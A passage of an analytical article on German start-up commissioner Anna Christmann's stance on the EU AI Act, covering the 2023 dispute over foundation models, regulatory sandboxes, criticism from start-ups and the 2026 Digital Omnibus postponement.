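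Christmann argued that Germany had a great opportunity in health care but needed to stop data protection from blocking innovations in the wrong places. She cited the electronic patient record as an example of progress. Patients now get one unless they object, and only 3 to 4 percent had objected. She concluded that people see the point of providing their data when a service is useful to them.

The figure is weaker evidence than she suggested, because the other 96 percent includes any patient who has never heard of the record or never got round to objecting. How often patients and doctors use the record would be a better test.

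She wanted similar pragmatism in the planned law on research data. She thought it unwise to treat publicly funded researchers as the "good guys" and privately funded ones with suspicion, because health companies needed research data too. Access to that data could matter more to a start-up that trains diagnostic software than anything in the AI Act. The government had already moved in her direction with its Health Data Use Act, which took effect in March 2024, and the BMWK expected the planned European Health Data Space to give start-ups new ways to use health data.

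### Had her view changed?

In November 2023 Christmann answered questions twice in the Bundestag's digital committee. The EU institutions were then negotiating the final text of the AI Act, and the Economy and Justice ministries led Germany's work on it.

On 8 November Christmann called for the AI Act to be finished within the European Parliament's term, for the sake of legal certainty. The Bundestag's minutes, *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023), also show that she thought some of the points under discussion would be better handled in technical standards than in the Act. She wasn't against firm prohibitions, and explained that the government wanted EU law to rule out real-time biometric identification in public spaces. It was still working out its position on identifying people from recordings afterwards.

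A week later, a member of the far-right AfD asked whether the Act was coming too late. Christmann replied that the priority was to finish the talks and have a reliable law, according to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023). She added that, besides guarding against certain risks, the Act was mainly meant to create a good environment for AI companies in Europe.

Her core argument therefore stayed the same. She wanted the law finished in 2023 and left unchanged in 2025, both times for the sake of certainty. Her emphasis on trust as a selling point seems newer, since in committee she had talked more about conditions for developers than about their customers. But in 2023 she was speaking for the government, so the comparison is weak evidence of how her own views developed.

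### The dispute over foundation models

The Act mainly sorts AI by use, so software that screens job applicants faces stricter rules than software that recommends films. Foundation models are hard to sort this way because they have no single use. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for all developers of these models, and a tiered plan backed by Parliament and the Spanish Council presidency would have put the most powerful models under stricter rules. Bareis (2023) dates the deadlock to 10 November, when Germany, France and Italy rejected the plan.

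On 18 November the three governments circulated a non-paper, an informal statement of their position. Instead of legal rules, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", a phrase quoted in Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that companies would have faced sanctions only after repeated breaches of the code. The word "mandatory" therefore overstates how binding the code would have been.

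Parliament objected, and by the end of the month Germany's data protection authorities had too, as Table.Media reported. At a Science Media Center press briefing (2023), one expert cited Elon Musk's Twitter as proof that a company can abandon self-regulation when it loses interest. According to a question in the Bundestag committee, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected the governments of protecting national champions such as Aleph Alpha.

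Bitkom, the digital industry association, backed the three governments. It argued that a model's size does not show how risky it is, that developers cannot foresee everything others will build on their models, and that strict rules could drive companies and experts abroad. The German AI Association (2023) was more cautious and welcomed the search for a compromise.

Start-ups had competing interests in how foundation models were regulated. Fewer duties would help the few companies that develop these models, but start-ups that build on other companies' models need to know what is in them to meet their own obligations. Franziska Brantner, a parliamentary state secretary in the Economy Ministry, also said after the negotiations that smaller firms with high-risk products may be liable for them and need the relevant information from the model's developer.

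On 15 November, three days before the non-paper, Christmann told the committee that Germany wanted to separate the development of models from their application. Transparency rules would apply to development, and the core of the Act would apply to applications. She noted that Parliament also wanted transparency rules. When an independent member raised Bengio's accusation, she answered that the government wanted a quick conclusion and the best conditions for those developing models in Europe, and that it had no other position.

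She was there to represent her ministry, and these answers do not show whether she personally favoured self-regulation. Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the liberal FDP had thanked her by name a week earlier for the German stance, but her own opinion can't be inferred from his thanks or from her party's position. Her fellow Green Tabea Rößner, who chaired the committee, supported the Greens in the European Parliament, who wanted risk-based rules similar to those in the EU's Digital Services Act.

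The negotiators reached agreement in December 2023. The table compares the non-paper with the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Question | Non-paper | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the duties? | In a code of conduct | In the Act, with codes of practice as one way to meet them |
| What must developers disclose? | Technical details, results of bias studies, intended uses | Technical documentation, information for companies building on the model, a summary of the training content |
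| What are the penalties? | None at first, sanctions after repeated breaches | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the dangers they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. A model's classification depends mainly on the computing power used to train it, but the number of users can count too.

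Brantner told the committee that the result was very close to what Germany had proposed, according to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023). She also said that Germany had never wanted to exclude foundation models from the regulation altogether, which is hard to reconcile with the non-paper. The governments got codes of practice but lost on the main point, because the duties are now law. These rules have applied since the summer of 2025, according to the Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*.

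### Do stable rules help investment?

Suppose an investor is considering a start-up whose software screens job applicants. If compliance will cost €200,000, the investor can include that in the price. But if the law may change next year, the start-up might have to rebuild its product, or a competitor that waited might avoid the cost altogether, so the investor has a good reason to wait too. Christmann's argument is strongest in this situation, and it works even if the rules aren't ideal. It is limited, though, because complying with stable rules can still be too expensive.

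Several experts and politicians agree with her that regulation can help innovation, though they offer arguments and predictions rather than measurements. In Meinungsbarometer.info's *Wie gut kann die EU KI regulieren*, the legal scholar Christian Djeffal argues that clear duties can limit a start-up's liability risks. Rößner predicted that more firms would use AI once they had legal certainty; only about 15 percent used it in 2023.

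The Economy Ministry's academic advisory board, the Wissenschaftlicher Beirat (2024), blamed Germany's and Europe's lag in AI partly on uncertainty about the rules and partly on poor infrastructure. It called for fibre networks, data centres and data that users can link. If the board is right, leaving the Act unchanged would solve only part of the problem.

The investment figures don't settle the matter. German venture capital slumped before the Act took effect in August 2024, and the number of new AI start-ups jumped in 2023, when nobody knew what the final law would contain. The uncertainty evidently didn't deter those founders, although starting a company takes far less money than a late financing round. Mistral raised its 2026 round after the rules for its models had begun to apply. ChatGPT's success probably influenced the founders and Mistral's investors more than the Act did.

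### Does trustworthiness win customers?

This claim is harder to defend. American and Chinese suppliers must also follow the Act when they sell in the EU, so compliance alone gives a German start-up no advantage over them there. It could help outside the EU, but supporters of the Act also hope for a "Brussels effect", in which companies worldwide adopt the EU's standard. Foreign competitors could then advertise their compliance too.

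High-risk AI systems will carry the CE mark, also used on toasters and toys, which shows that a product meets legal minimums but not that it is of high quality. A voluntary seal could show that a system exceeds those minimums. Volker Wissing's Digital Ministry was developing test standards for such a seal under a programme called Mission KI.

Christmann's idea is most plausible for buyers such as hospitals and public authorities, which must answer for mistakes. The Schwarz Group's backing for Cohere and Aleph Alpha suggests that at least one large German company expects demand for "sovereign" AI. But customers for such systems want control over their data and suppliers, which is a different selling point from compliance with the AI Act. A proper test of her claim would compare what customers pay for certified and uncertified products that do the same job.

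### What became of the sandboxes?

Germany had pushed for AI sandboxes throughout the negotiations, and Christmann cited them in committee as proof that the government cared about developers. When she was asked how many the government was funding at the time, she said the ministry would have to count them.

Under the Act, a company and an authority agree on a plan for developing and testing an AI system, and the authority advises the company as it carries out the plan. If the company follows the plan and the advice in good faith, it faces no fines under the Act for mistakes made during the test, but it remains liable for any damage to others. Small firms and start-ups get priority access, generally free of charge.

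The sandboxes fill a gap in the Act. It exempts research and development, but the Wissenschaftlicher Beirat pointed out that the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions and would therefore do little for innovation. Authorities can also learn from the tests. A speaker in a podcast by the German research centre ZEVEDI called the Act something of a regulatory shot in the dark, which the sandboxes could help correct over time.

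The government won the provisions it wanted, but German start-ups had to wait for the practical arrangements. In September 2024 the ministry was still examining how to implement the sandbox rules. Two years later, the new government's plans included AI sandboxes in health care.

The general sandbox law, by contrast, was meant to allow tests that other laws, such as those on transport, would prevent. The government wanted the cabinet to adopt it by the end of 2024 and then send it to parliament, but the coalition collapsed that November, leaving hardly any time to pass it before the February 2025 election. A separate online portal with advice on sandboxes was due to open that spring as a three-year pilot.

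### The critics

Wissing, an FDP politician when the Act was negotiated, wanted a lighter law. In December 2023 he warned against making Europe the most strictly regulated market. After the Act came into force, he said he would have liked more innovation-friendly rules and that start-ups did not want to spend their money on lawyers, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Wissing*. Like Christmann, he wanted reliable AI to become a European brand. But her argument implies that a new round of negotiations would create more legal work, at least for a few years.

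Thomas Jarzombek, Christmann's Christian Democrat predecessor as start-up commissioner, was harsher. He called the compromise the "worst of both worlds" because it allowed some biometric surveillance and burdened foundation models with bureaucracy. The argument that the rules bring stability only weakly answers his objection to the rules themselves.

Folschweiller (2026) observes that EU technology laws mostly treat start-ups and large corporations alike, although start-ups have less money and fewer staff, and their investors want rapid growth. A company with ten employees may need the same risk assessment as one with ten thousand. Christmann's call for pragmatism and the priority access to sandboxes would help the smaller company, but it would still bear most of the cost.

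Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger gave an example of the founders' complaint in a Bundestag speech, *Zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über KI* (Wildberger, 2026). He described a founder from Munich whose AI makes production up to 20 percent more efficient. He said her first customer was in the United States because the legal framework there was faster and easier to deal with.

The story counts against the idea that European rules attract customers, but it is one case, and Wildberger told it in March 2026, before the Act's high-risk duties applied. The obstacle may have been other laws or fear of future rules. Christmann could have used that fear to support her own position.

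Germany's delays made such fears more reasonable. The country missed the August 2025 deadline for naming its supervisory authorities because the coalition had ended early. In October 2025 the Greens called for faster implementation in their motion *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz ermöglichen* (Lenhard, von Notz and colleagues, 2025). The Bundestag's digital committee did not report on the implementing law until June 2026.

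The Bundestag has since passed it, but the internet industry association eco fears that authorities will each apply the Act differently, because the coordinating centre at the Federal Network Agency cannot give them instructions. In 2023 Christmann defended the government's plan to leave supervision to each sector's existing authorities, which was meant to prevent bottlenecks. That arrangement may now make the rules less predictable for start-ups.

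### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the Act, which Christmann had advised against. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027, and the duties for AI in products already covered by EU safety law from August 2027 to August 2028.

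The change took eight months, not the several years of uncertainty she had predicted, and it left the basic structure of the Act in place. There was also a practical reason for it, as the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. Christmann wanted reliable rules, but without a postponement start-ups would have had to meet duties that had not yet been spelled out in detail. In 2023 she had herself favoured leaving some points to standards, and Brantner had warned that agreeing on them would not be easy.

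Christmann gave her keynote more than a year before the Omnibus became law, so we can't tell from it whether she would have accepted such a delay as pragmatic implementation. But the timing supports her warning. The new dates became law only six days before the first of the old deadlines. Start-ups that had prepared on time had spent money they could have kept for another 16 months, while those that had bet on a delay lost nothing, so companies now have a reason to make the same bet before December 2027.
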